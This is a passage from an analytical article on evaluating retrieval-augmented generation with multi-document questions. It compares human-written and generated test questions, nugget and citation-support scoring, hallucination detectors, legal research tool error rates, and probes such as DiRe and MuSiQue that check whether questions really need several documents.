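| Top 20 from a keyword search | 37.3 | 35.1 |

Perfect search raised the models' scores by about ten points, but the scores were still far from perfect. Most of the remaining gap probably came from difficulty combining the evidence, though errors by the judge model may account for some of it.

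Both models did worse with ordinary search than with no documents, even though their instructions allowed them to ignore irrelevant ones. The search ran only once per question and returned 20 paragraphs, tables or lists, too few to hold all the evidence for a question that needs 43 pages. An agent that worked through the steps one by one might do much better, but Wolfson and colleagues didn't test one.

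MoNaCo also instructed the models to answer every question. It therefore measures whether a system finds and combines a lot of evidence, but does not test abstention.

### What human authorship costs, and what it misses

Writing the questions accounts for only 6 percent of the estimated payments to crowdworkers, who earned 90 cents for writing a question, 50 cents for breaking one into steps, 50 cents for a list answer and 20 cents for a single answer. At those rates, the payments total roughly 28,000 dollars, or 21 dollars for each finished question. The estimate leaves out repeated answers, platform fees and the researchers' own time. Even at one minute each, the 90,773 small answers would take about 1,500 hours.

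People still have to check generated questions, which takes time and money. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two human-written reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). They then paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to the generated items so that they could remove ambiguous ones. Language researchers also spent 16 paid hours comparing 188 pairs of human-written and generated items, or about five minutes per pair.

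Human answers go out of date, too. Wolfson and colleagues expect 16.1 percent of the answers in MoNaCo to change every year and another 34.1 percent every few years. Answers in a test on a fixed corpus go out of date only when the corpus changes.

The more serious weakness is that real questions cover less of the material. The students' questions with an identifiable source led to 53 different pages, while the generated ones led to 165. A sample of real questions can also miss rare but important topics. If one in a hundred questions to the company library concerns safety inspections, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing none about them.

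MoNaCo is also weaker evidence for this view than it first appears, because its workers imagined other people's needs and the researchers had asked for breadth by showing them time-consuming examples. It shows that people can write natural questions that need dozens of documents, but not that employees often have such questions. The Warsaw questions came from real users and were often vague, but those that Kucia and Gawlik could score had one source page each. Overall, there is good evidence that real questions are vaguer than generated ones, but only weak evidence that they are broader.

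### How finely to sort the questions

A test maker has to sort a sample of questions into types to see which kinds it lacks. Fensore and colleagues studied how many types are useful. They generated questions that varied in complexity, type of answer, or how far the wording departed from the source, and divided each property into two, four or eight types. The table gives the standard deviation of answer quality across the types. A higher number means the division exposes larger differences in performance.

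| Property | 2 types | 4 types | 8 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Type of answer | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

Sorting questions into four types worked better than two for every property, but eight types improved on four only for complexity. Even that gain may be partly chance, because some of the eight groups had only about 40 questions, and results from small groups vary more. People also found the finer types hard to apply, and two annotators agreed on only 28.6 percent of the questions they sorted. The experiment used one keyword search and one small model, so the results may not hold for other systems. Still, splitting 100 real questions into eight types leaves only about a dozen in each, so four types is probably the most a sample that size can support.

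### Do generated and human questions rank systems alike?

If generated questions rank systems correctly, a company that only wants to pick the best one has little reason to pay for human questions. Whether they do is the main point on which the two views could be tested against each other.

Generated and human questions gave broadly similar results when van Elburg and colleagues compared four search set-ups, which gave the model one passage, up to five, up to ten, or exactly ten however poor the match. The exception was context precision, a judge model's rating of how high the useful passages came in the results. The top passage alone was usually enough for the generated questions, but not for most of the human sets. A test maker relying on the generated questions would have underrated the benefit of fetching several passages, which is a serious fault in a test of combining documents.

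*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared how 35 search systems from a 2023 TREC exercise scored on 51 human queries and 31 written by GPT-4 or an older model, T5. Scores were generally higher on the generated queries, and systems built on GPT benefited when GPT-4 had written the queries, but the systems' overall rankings were similar on both sets.

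Most of the evidence on changes of writing model comes from tests without any search. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, generated counterparts to 12 human question sets and ranked 13 models on both. *YourBench* (2025) did the same for seven subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Gill and colleagues ranked five models on their two reading tests.

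| Comparison | What changed | Systems | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Elburg and colleagues | Search settings | 4 | τ = 0.67 to 0.84 on three measures, 0.08 on context precision |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Search system | 35 | "Moderate to high" τ |
| Kucia and Gawlik | Search settings | 3 | Leader lost its lead, by 3 of 165 questions |
| Van Elburg and colleagues | Writing model | 4 or 5 | Inconsistent τ, sometimes negative |
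| Majurski and Matuszek | Model, no search | 13 | ρ = 0.91 multiple choice, 0.61 open-ended |
| *YourBench* | Model, no search | 8 | ρ = 1.00 on averages over subjects |
| Gill and colleagues | Model, no search | 5 | τ = 1.0 on DROP, −0.2 on CondaQA (calculated from their scores) |

Here τ is Kendall's tau and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

The two highest correlations for models are less reassuring than they look. Majurski and Matuszek's 0.61 is the more relevant of their figures because document question answering calls for written answers. But that correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.85 depending on which model wrote the questions, and it was only 0.43 for GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time. The perfect correlation in *YourBench* comes from averaging seven subjects. A company usually cares only about its own subject, and the correlation across the 56 separate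 pairs of model and subject was 0.30.

Gill and colleagues' results show that the agreement can be unpredictable. Questions generated by the same model, with much the same procedure, preserved the order of all five models on DROP but moved GPT-4o from last place to first on CondaQA. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions and still dropped from second place to fourth, so an advantage on its own questions doesn't explain the change. Some of the changes in rank may be noise, because several neighbouring models scored within two or three points of each other.

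None of these comparisons used generated questions that required searching for several documents and combining them. CoverSynth did use such questions, but it compared how well generated and human question sets distinguish between systems and did not test whether both sets rank the systems in the same order.

A decisive experiment would need more systems. If d of m pairs of systems come out in the opposite order, and there are no ties, then:

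τ = 1 − 2d / m

*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests a minimum Kendall's τ of 0.9 between the two system rankings when machine-made relevance labels replace human ones. Five systems form ten pairs, and reversing one pair lowers τ to 0.8, so the two rankings would have to be identical to pass. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and up to nine could be reversed without falling below the minimum.

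The twenty systems could combine four search methods with five writing models, all working on one private library. Employees would write one set of multi-document questions, and a generator with CoverSynth's checks would produce another with the same number of documents per question. People would grade all the answers. The researchers should calculate τ for the search methods with the model held constant, and for the models with the search method held constant. They should also split the human questions at random and compare the two halves. If τ between the halves is only 0.8, a τ of 0.8 between the human and generated sets is not evidence against the generated set. A third set, in which a model rewrites the employees' questions in full sentences, would show whether any disagreement comes from the wording or the choice of topic.

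### The manager's question as an employee might type it

Real questions also make marking harder. An employee with the manager's problem might just type "how much did the failed inspections cost us".

| What the marker has to settle | Manager's question | Employee's question |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | Not stated |
| Costs that count | Repairs | Repairs, and perhaps fines or lost production |
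| Form of the answer | One figure per plant | A total, or one figure per plant |
| Required facts | Three plants and two costs | Depends on the choices above |
| What the library lacks | Gdansk repair cost | Gdansk repair cost, and any fines or lost production |

Suppose a system replies "105,000 euros". This clearly fails the manager because it names no plants and leaves out Gdansk. The employee probably wanted a single figure like this, but it is too low if the Gdansk repair cost anything. Another system replies that Leeds and Porto cost 105,000 euros together and that the Gdansk cost is missing. A third asks whether she means repairs only. One careful marker might prefer the second reply, while another might prefer the third.

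It's also unclear whether the gold documents should still include D1 and D2, because a system can add up the invoices D5 and D6 without opening any inspection report.

The person asking could clear up most of the ambiguity by adding a line about what they wanted to know. Researchers can request this in a survey, but old logs don't include it, so test makers tend to drop awkward questions. Vague questions are the most likely to be dropped before the test is run, even though they are the best reason to consult real users. For one of van Elburg and colleagues' company datasets, an expert kept only the "relevant and sensible" queries from the log, and Kucia and Gawlik had to exclude about half of the students' questions from their search scores.

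## The case for checking answers statement by statement

The employee who types "how much did the failed inspections cost us" may have no single right answer in mind, but if the reply includes "the Leeds repair cost 40,000 euros", a marker can still check whether invoice D5 supports that. Marking each statement separately therefore works for generated questions, real questions, and answers that nobody foresaw when writing the answer key.

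The case is strongest for long answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight research systems that answer legal questions. One of them, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made an average of 17.9 claims per answer about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Only 1.5 percent of its claims lacked support, but 20.1 percent of its answers contained at least one such claim. Chance alone would produce something similar. If each of n claims independently has a probability u of lacking support, the probability that an answer contains at least one is:

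1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

With 18 claims and u = 0.015, this comes to 24 percent. A marker who passes or fails whole answers would learn that one answer in five is faulty, but not that half of the faulty answers contain only one bad claim. A marker who compares only the conclusion with a key might pass most of the faulty answers. A lawyer who relies on an answer needs to know which sentence to remove.

### Nuggets and support

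Checking each statement for support catches invented claims but not omissions. The reply "Leeds failed its inspection" is fully supported but almost useless to the manager. Test makers therefore also check answers against nuggets, the facts that an answer should include.

TREC's assessors first used nuggets in 2003, to mark answers to questions that asked for definitions. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, adapted the method to RAG. A language model reads the relevant documents and drafts up to 30 facts, and an assessor spends about an hour per question adding, deleting and merging them. The final list separates vital nuggets, which a good answer must contain, from "okay" ones, which are merely worth having. For each nugget i, the marker gives a score sᵢ of 1 if the answer contains it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not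 at all. With N nuggets:

nugget recall = Σ sᵢ / N

TREC's main score, strict vital recall, ignores the okay nuggets and gives no half marks.

To measure support, the marker compares each sentence a with a document d that it cites and gives a score s(a, d), again 1, 0.5 or 0. Then:

support precision = Σ s(a, d) / number of citations checked

support recall = Σ s(a, d) / number of sentences

A sentence without a citation lowers support recall but leaves support precision unchanged.

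The manager's question had five nuggets, and the admission that the documents do not state the Gdansk cost can serve as a sixth. Suppose three replies each put one statement in each sentence:

| Reply | Nugget recall | Support precision | Support recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out Gdansk altogether | 4/6 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Invents a Gdansk cost and cites D4 for it | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Admits, without a citation, that the Gdansk cost is missing | 6/6 | 5/5 | 5/6 |

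The reply with the invented cost scores higher than the incomplete one on nugget recall alone. It also scores higher, by 0.83 to 0.80, if the test maker combines nugget recall and support precision into F1. A company that fears invented figures more than missing information should therefore report the two scores separately or set a minimum for support precision.

The score also depends on the labels. If the test maker labels the three failed inspections "vital" and everything else "okay", the reply with the invented cost gets a perfect strict vital recall score.

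Support recall has a different fault, which is that it gives the honest reply and the reply with the invented cost the same score, 5/6. TREC treats any sentence without a citation as unsupported, but no document can support a statement that a document is missing. A test with gaps in its library therefore has to exempt such admissions from the support check and score them separately.

### What TREC found when it measured both

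One of the 105 requests in the 2025 TREC exercise on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is about how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes. GPT-4.1 split each request into at most ten sub-narratives, such as "Inclusion in sports", and people corrected the lists. The systems' answers could be up to 400 words long and had to cite web passages for their sentences.

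Assessors used the sub-narratives to grade passages from 0 to 4. An unrelated passage gets 0, and one with only general information gets 1. A passage gets 2 if it covers one sub-narrative, 3 if it covers two or three, and 4 if it covers four or more. Grading by breadth may mislead in a test of combining documents. Even if invoice D5 were the only document with the Leeds figure, it would get only a 2, while a general memo about inspections and repairs would get a 3.

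Upadhyay and colleagues published nugget scores for 22 of the requests and support scores for 17, all from human markers. The systems that did well on one measure often did badly on the other:

| System | Strict vital recall | Support precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
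| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Kun-Third had the highest nugget score, and no-llm-refined had the highest support score. The name no-llm-refined suggests that the system worked without a language model, perhaps by copying sentences from the passages. Copying is an easy way to score well on support, and this system would have ranked first on a test that measured only support. The system uema2lab_base had the opposite problem: it found more than a quarter of the vital facts but hardly ever cited a passage that supported them.

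Kun-Third also covered 70 percent of the sub-narratives, which looks much better than its 39 percent of vital nuggets. A sub-narrative counts as covered once the answer fully contains any one of its nuggets, so a reply that names only Leeds would count as covering the whole topic of which plants failed.

A second TREC exercise from the same year, RAGTIME, links the two measures. Systems received four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian and had to write short reports in English (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). A nugget counts only if the citations attached to its sentence support that sentence. A system therefore gets no credit for a fact from its training data if it cites the wrong article.

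Under this stricter rule, the system with the best coverage found 23 percent of the nuggets, or fewer than four of the average 16 per request, and supported 31 percent of its sentences. The system with the best support supported 64 percent of its sentences and found 18 percent of the nuggets. Good coverage evidently doesn't have to come at the expense of support, because the organizers' own baseline found nearly as many nuggets as the best system, also about 23 percent, and supported 55 percent of its sentences.

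Checking answers sentence by sentence takes a lot of work. The 34 requests that assessors marked needed 25,032 judgments of whether a document supports a sentence. People made 17,071 of them. An error in distributing the work left the other 7,961 unmade, and GPT-5 Mini filled them in. If every missing judgment had been decided in the systems' favor, the ranking by support would have agreed only moderately with the published one (Kendall's tau of 0.48).

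### Listing the likely errors in advance

*ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this work by giving each question two lists, one of topics a good answer covers and one of plausible topics the documents do not support for that question. A model extracts the topics from an answer and compares them with both lists. The coverage score is the F1 of topic precision and recall. The error score records whether the answer contains any topic from the unsupported list.

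The makers build the second list by taking topics from the answers to similar questions and using a model to check whether each also belongs in the answer at hand. Suitable topics are added to the first list, and plausible but unsuitable ones go on the second. For the manager's question, the second list might include an inspection from the wrong year, but it would include an invented Gdansk cost of 30,000 euros only if someone had anticipated that figure. The invented cost would still lower topic precision, but so would a correct, well-supported detail missing from the first list. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that their error score does not measure factual accuracy in general.

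The eleven RAG set-ups tested all used the same small language model. HippoRAG had the best coverage, 56.6 out of 100, but also the most errors, with 38.7 percent of its answers including topics listed as unsupported. KET-RAG had the lowest error rate, 8.5 percent, but its coverage was only 24.5. The error rates seem to include only questions that list unsupported topics, because ArchRAG's error rate is 33.3 percent on one type of question where only four out of 150 have such a list.

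Systems with similar coverage can have different error rates. ArchRAG and one version of LightRAG both scored about 50 on coverage, but their error rates were 38.2 and 26.0 percent. The results are weaker evidence of how well systems combine documents, because 422 of the 869 questions ask for a summary of a single document.

### When a conclusion needs two documents

A test of combining documents should reward the sentence "The Leeds and Porto repairs cost 105,000 euros in total", with citations to D5 and D6. RAGTIME would reject it because assessors count a sentence as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it on its own, and each invoice covers only one plant. The system would also get no credit for the nugget, since nuggets count only in supported sentences. Two sentences, one for each invoice, would pass, so the rule favors a system that lists the figures and leaves the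 manager to add them up.

Lawrie and colleagues are strict because a label of "partially supported" doesn't record which part of the sentence has support, so half marks could reward a sentence that joins a true cost to an invented one. It is unclear how much the rule affected the 2025 results. The team with the best support score cited almost exactly one document per sentence, so the rule could hardly have lowered its score. Another team averaged 3.4 citations per sentence, and none of its systems had support for more than 13 percent of sentences. But those systems also found very few nuggets, so they probably had other problems.

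The TREC RAG exercise handles the total a little better, but for the wrong reason. Its assessors read only the first document that a sentence cites, so they would find part of the total in the Leeds invoice and give half marks.

In *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) compare several ways of marking citations and propose their own, MiRAGE (not the question generator of the same name). An older scheme, ALCE, has the marker read all the cited documents together, so a total added up from several documents passes. Martin and colleagues object that both ALCE and the every-document rule mark whole sentences, so a long sentence fails if one part is unsupported. They split sentences into smaller claims before marking them.

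Splitting an answer into claims helps with "Leeds cost 40,000 euros and Porto cost 65,000", because each of the two claims has its own invoice. It doesn't help with the total, which is a single claim that needs both invoices. The new scheme's check on whether an answer credits the right sources would even count against the total, because Martin and colleagues accept only documents that establish a claim individually, and no document in the library does that for the total.

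Splitting a sentence into facts works better when the marker also reads the sources together. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a physics video. The sentence cites both the sound and the picture, and it contains two facts. One fact needs both sources, and the other needs only the sound. Both facts have support, so recall is 1.0. Three of the four fact-source pairs are useful, so precision is 0.75.

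If the marker reads the cited documents together, a system can score well by citing all twelve after every sentence, because the right ones will always be included. To catch this, ALCE removes one citation at a time and checks whether the sentence still has support. If D3, D5 and D6 are cited for the total, D3 is padding because D5 and D6 support the total without it. The marker should also check whether each document is enough on its own. Otherwise, when the email D4 and its copy D7 are both cited, each would look like padding because the other still supports the sentence.

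*MAVIS* (2025) uses a simpler check that brings back the original problem. It measures recall against all the cited documents together, but measures precision by scoring each document separately and averaging the scores. The total would get full marks for recall, but if the marker judged each invoice partly relevant, it would get only 0.5 for precision, even though both citations are necessary.

The wording of the judge model's instructions also affects the results. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the judge reads all the cited passages together, but its instructions define full support as support for "most information" in the statement. A statement with two correct costs and one invented cost could be judged fully supported.

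*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has the most useful addition for testing synthesis. Its judge model lists the documents that support a claim and sets a separate flag if no single document is enough but several together are. Counting the flagged claims would show how often a system draws a conclusion from several documents, which neither nugget recall nor support precision measures.

| Rule | Mark for the 105,000-euro total, citing D5 and D6 |
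|---|---|
| Every cited document must be enough alone | 0 |
| Read the first cited document only | 0.5 |
| Score each document and take the average | 0.5 |
| Read all cited documents together | 1 |
| Read them together and flag joint support | 1, with a flag |

Systems also differ in how well they cite multiple sources for the same statement. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a method that groups matching claims from different documents before writing found 64 percent of the sources for statements supported by two or more documents. Without the grouping step, it found 31 percent. A method that starts by selecting passages found 38 percent. Citing the two likeliest documents every time found 57 percent, but only 55 percent of those citations were right, compared with 75 percent for the grouping method.

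### How detectors find unsupported statements

Few companies can pay people to make 25,000 judgments, so most large tests rely on automatic detectors. A typical detector first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, turning "It cost 40,000 euros" into "The Leeds repair cost 40,000 euros". It then pairs each claim with evidence and uses a language model to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither. For example, D3 contradicts "Turin failed its inspection", while no document supports or contradicts an invented cost for Gdansk. Das and colleagues count both contradicted and unsupported claims as hallucinations, but also report contradictions separately because they consider a wrong statement of the law more serious than an unsupported one.

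The result depends on which documents the marker checks. The statement "Porto failed its inspection", with a citation to D1, fails when checked against D1 alone but passes when checked against the whole library. The marker also has to define support precisely enough for the subject. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source must be real and relevant, and must also apply to the right jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding. In the company library, a 2023 report that Leeds failed would not support a statement about 2025.

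Some detectors do not use documents. They run the same question through the system several times and flag disagreement between the answers. This might expose a Gdansk cost that is 30,000 euros in one answer and 45,000 in another. It would miss a figure that the model learned in training and repeats every time, so it is a poor substitute for reading the documents.

Two detectors can also disagree about the same answers. Das and colleagues report that 15.5 percent of answers on Luxembourg's civil code from GPT-4 with a keyword search contained a claim that was unsupported or contradicted. Yet they report contradicted claims in 20.8 percent of the same answers, which would be impossible if both figures came from one set of labels. The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different detectors. If so, a published rate depends partly on which detector the researchers chose.

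### Planting false statements to test a detector

To find out what a detector misses, researchers need texts whose errors they already know, and the easiest way to get such texts is to plant the errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs written before 2022, when few lawyers could have used a language model. They altered half of the excerpts, each in one of five ways: citing a case that doesn't exist, attaching the wrong name to a real citation, changing the page number, replacing words in a quotation with synonyms, or changing what the court had decided.

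Planted errors may not resemble those that language models make, so the researchers added 300 model-written summaries of court decisions. They checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. The complete set contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

| Detector | Faulty passages found | Flagged passages that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without searching | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, as a searching agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
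| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, as a searching agent | 62.8% | 76.1% |

At these rates, a reviewer checking a text with 100 errors would read about 207 flags from the GPT-5 agent to find 84 errors, or about 83 flags from Claude Code to find 63. The GPT-5 agent suits a law firm that needs to catch as many errors as possible, while Claude Code is better for comparing systems, where many false alarms could hide the real differences.

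Many of the mistakes came from missing documents. The GPT-5 agent caught 95 percent of the altered quotations but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers, largely because the free case database often lacks official page numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as false 66 percent of the 132 correct citations that the database didn't recognize, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. A detector for a company library needs access to every document that the answering system can read, or it will also flag correct citations as false.

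A detector's precision also depends on how many errors the text contains. Let π be the share of false statements, r the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of sound statements that it flags by mistake. Then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a checker flags 84 percent of false statements and 5 percent of true ones. If a quarter of the statements are false, as in this test, its precision (the share of flagged statements that are actually false) is 0.85. If only 1.5 percent are false, as for GPT-5 on the GDPR, precision falls to 0.20. Researchers who want to estimate the error rate of a good system should therefore have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged statements.

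For the inspection library, a test maker could change 40,000 euros to 45,000, swap the citations for the two invoices, and add a cost for Gdansk. She should also plant a wrong total, such as 115,000 euros, next to the two correct costs. A detector can catch that error only by reading both invoices and adding the costs. Liu and colleagues planted no comparable error.

### Unsupported statements in legal tools

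The best-known error rates for commercial products come from law. In a preregistered evaluation cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, though some sellers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates as 17 percent for Lexis+ AI, 33 percent for Westlaw's AI research tool and 43 percent for GPT-4.

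These figures come from a 2024 study, though researchers still cited them in October 2026. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because of their age. The same article reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, which the lawyer had apparently used after August 2025. Such cases show that errors still reach the courts, but we can't tell from them how often this happens because nobody counts the briefs without errors.

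Error rates measured on older models may not be an upper limit for newer ones. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive default ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so there is more to check. These models were drafting documents rather than answering from a fixed library, so the rates for RAG products may have changed differently.

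Das and colleagues report the most detailed recent figures, although they tested research systems rather than products, and their newest model was GPT-5. Depending on the system and the body of law, 1.2 to 17.9 percent of claims lacked support, and 8.3 to 48.3 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Only the second range is comparable with the rates for commercial products, which also count whole answers.

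GPT-5 with a keyword search made faulty claims in 8.3 percent of its answers about the civil code, the lowest rate of any system tested. Das and colleagues then had an outside legal expert write 71 new questions about the same code. The system's rate on those questions was 33.8 percent, tied for second worst among the six systems retested, while GPT-4 with a search by meaning stayed at about 9 percent. Statement-by-statement marking can locate the faults in an answer to any question, but the resulting rates, and even which system does best, still depend on the questions asked.

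## Does the question really need more than one document?

When a test maker writes a question from D1 and D5, both become gold documents. The question is labeled multi-document only because of how it was written, and critics have repeatedly shown that systems can answer such questions without combining the documents.

HotpotQA was the first large dataset tested for whether its questions need more than one document. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) gave graduate students 200 of its bridge questions but withheld one of the two gold paragraphs. The students still scored an F1 of 82, compared with 87 for another group who saw all the paragraphs.

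Recent models also often answer correctly without all the evidence. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that three 2026 models had answered correctly, deleted one piece of gold evidence and asked again. The deletion prevented a right answer only 16.6 percent of the time on HotpotQA, 17.0 percent on the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 27.4 percent on MuSiQue, whose makers designed it to block shortcuts. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text hardly changed the models' accuracy, so the method seems sound.

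The test makers' questions do have two steps, but Min and colleagues point out that whether a reader has to take both also depends on the text supplied with the question.

### Four kinds of shortcut

Sometimes one document is enough to answer the question. A HotpotQA question asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so a reader can answer without the shipbuilding clue or the document it comes from.

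A question can also be answerable from one document if only that document contains the right type of answer. Another question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects the bonobo, and from another that the bonobo was called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system could find the name without reading about the reserve. In the inspection library, any question about "the repair cost" would have the same weakness if there were only one invoice.

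A system may also match two clues separately without connecting them. Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. If only one paragraph mentions the Cold War and only one mentions independence, a system can pick out both and answer "India" without comparing the dates.

Finally, the model may remember the fact from training and need no document at all.

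Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractor paragraphs were too weak, mostly because only one paragraph contained the right type of answer. Another 26 had a redundant clue, 8 were single-step questions, and 4 had faulty answers. Comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, were more likely to need both paragraphs. On these, a model that read one paragraph at a time did little better than chance.

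A larger collection makes shortcuts harder but does not remove them. The same one-paragraph model's F1 fell from 67 to 39 when it worked from 500 paragraphs found by a keyword search. About half of that drop came from the search missing the gold paragraphs, since adding them raised the score to 53.

### Measuring shortcuts with the DiRe probe

These results showed that a system could cheat on HotpotQA. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, worked out how much of a given system's score came from what they call disconnected reasoning. For a question with two gold documents, their DiRe probe works like this:

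1. Remove the first gold document, ask the question, and record the answer and the system's confidence in it.
2. Put that document back, remove the second, and ask again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.
4. If that answer is right, the system could have reached it without ever seeing both documents together.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n gold documents into two groups, and the question counts as solvable by disconnected reasoning if at least one division works. Five gold documents can be divided in 15 ways, so testing every division takes 30 runs, two for each division.

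The researchers gave each question the lower of its normal score and its probe score, so that the probe got no credit for answers the system normally gets wrong. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, and disconnected reasoning accounted for all but 17.5 points. A much simpler, older network earned about as many points from combining facts. Most of XLNet's apparent progress over that network therefore came from better use of shortcuts.

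A model that has already memorized when the Cold War began can connect the dates properly without that document, but the probe will count its reasoning as disconnected. This weakness matters more now than it did in 2020. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge it and suggest also asking the model whether the supplied text is sufficient, because a system that connects facts should detect when one is missing. Adding that requirement cut the F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

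The probe also suits bridge questions better than parallel ones. In the part of the manager's question that asks for the failed plants, nothing in D1 helps a system find D2, so the system should collect the plants separately and join the results. For that part, the maker only has to check that each document is needed.

### MuSiQue builds the dependence in

The same researchers then tried to prevent shortcuts while writing the questions. In *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), they joined questions from existing datasets into chains of two to four steps. Two questions can form a chain if the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second, the answer to the second doesn't appear in the first, and the questions come from different paragraphs.

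The valve question could come from such a pair. "Which plant failed its inspection because of a valve?" gives Leeds, and "What did the Leeds repair cost?" gives 40,000 euros. To test the link, the maker hides the name and asks a model "What did the ___ repair cost?" With invoices for both Leeds and Porto in the library, the model can't tell which one is meant, so the pair passes. If Leeds had the only invoice, the model would answer correctly and the maker would discard the pair. The researchers kept a two-step question only if it met this condition:

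M(q₂ with a₁ hidden, C) ≠ a₂, and M(q₁, no text) ≠ a₁

Here M is the model's answer, q₁ and q₂ are the two questions, a₁ and a₂ are their answers, and C is the supplied text. The second half of the condition rejects first questions that the model can answer from memory. Ideally the second question should pass the same check without the text, but the researchers applied it only to the first, partly because hiding the name already removes some of the second questions that would fail.

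To explain the aim, the researchers suppose that a system gets each of k steps right with probability p, so it completes the chain with probability pᵏ. Let r be its chance of guessing the last step correctly without the earlier ones. With p = 0.9 and three steps, the system succeeds 73 percent of the time by working through all three, so it does better by skipping the first two if r is above 0.73.

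Only 26.5 percent of the second questions survived the filter. Crowdworkers then turned the chains into natural sentences, and the makers added distractors from paragraphs that answered other questions in the pool, so that the gold paragraphs would not stand out. The table compares F1 scores on the 24,814-question result with those on HotpotQA:

| Reader | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
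| Model using disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Model reading one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model reading only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |

Without the filter, the one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2. Without a strict separation of training and test questions, it would have scored 85.1.

A filter can remove only the shortcuts that its own models can take. The MuSiQue team filtered with Longformer, a model from 2020. In 2026, Tao and colleagues deleted a gold paragraph, and newer models still answered nearly three quarters of the time.

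### CRUMQs and newer material

Models can easily memorize Wikipedia facts, so some test sets use text newer than the models. For *MultiHop-RAG*, Tang and Yang (2024) chose 609 news articles published between September and December 2023, after the training cutoffs of several leading models. GPT-4 restated sentences from the articles as short claims, and Tang and Yang grouped two to four claims about the same entity or topic. GPT-4 then wrote questions from these groups. The set has 2,556 questions, of which 301 have no answer in the articles.

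Many of those questions are easy to answer by guessing. Comparisons and questions about time make up 64 percent of the answerable ones, and the answer is usually yes, no, before or after. One example restates what *Fortune* and *The Sydney Morning Herald* each wrote about interest rates and asks whether they wrote it. A model given neither article would probably answer yes. Most of the other questions ask for an entity that several claims describe, and one description may be enough to identify it. "Which plant had a faulty valve and a 40,000-euro repair?" draws on D1 and D5, but either one gives the answer.

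Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, tried to fix both problems. They call their questions CRUMQs and produce them in five steps:

1. A language model extracts topics from users' requests and the gold documents for those requests, and near-duplicates are dropped.
2. A program collects up to 200 recent articles on each topic from Google News, PubMed and preprint servers.
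3. The makers split the gold documents and the new articles into passages and form groups of two to six, each with at least one passage from a new article. A model writes up to ten questions per group that draw on several passages.
4. For each question, a search fetches ten passages from the original corpus, and a model checks that they do not answer it.
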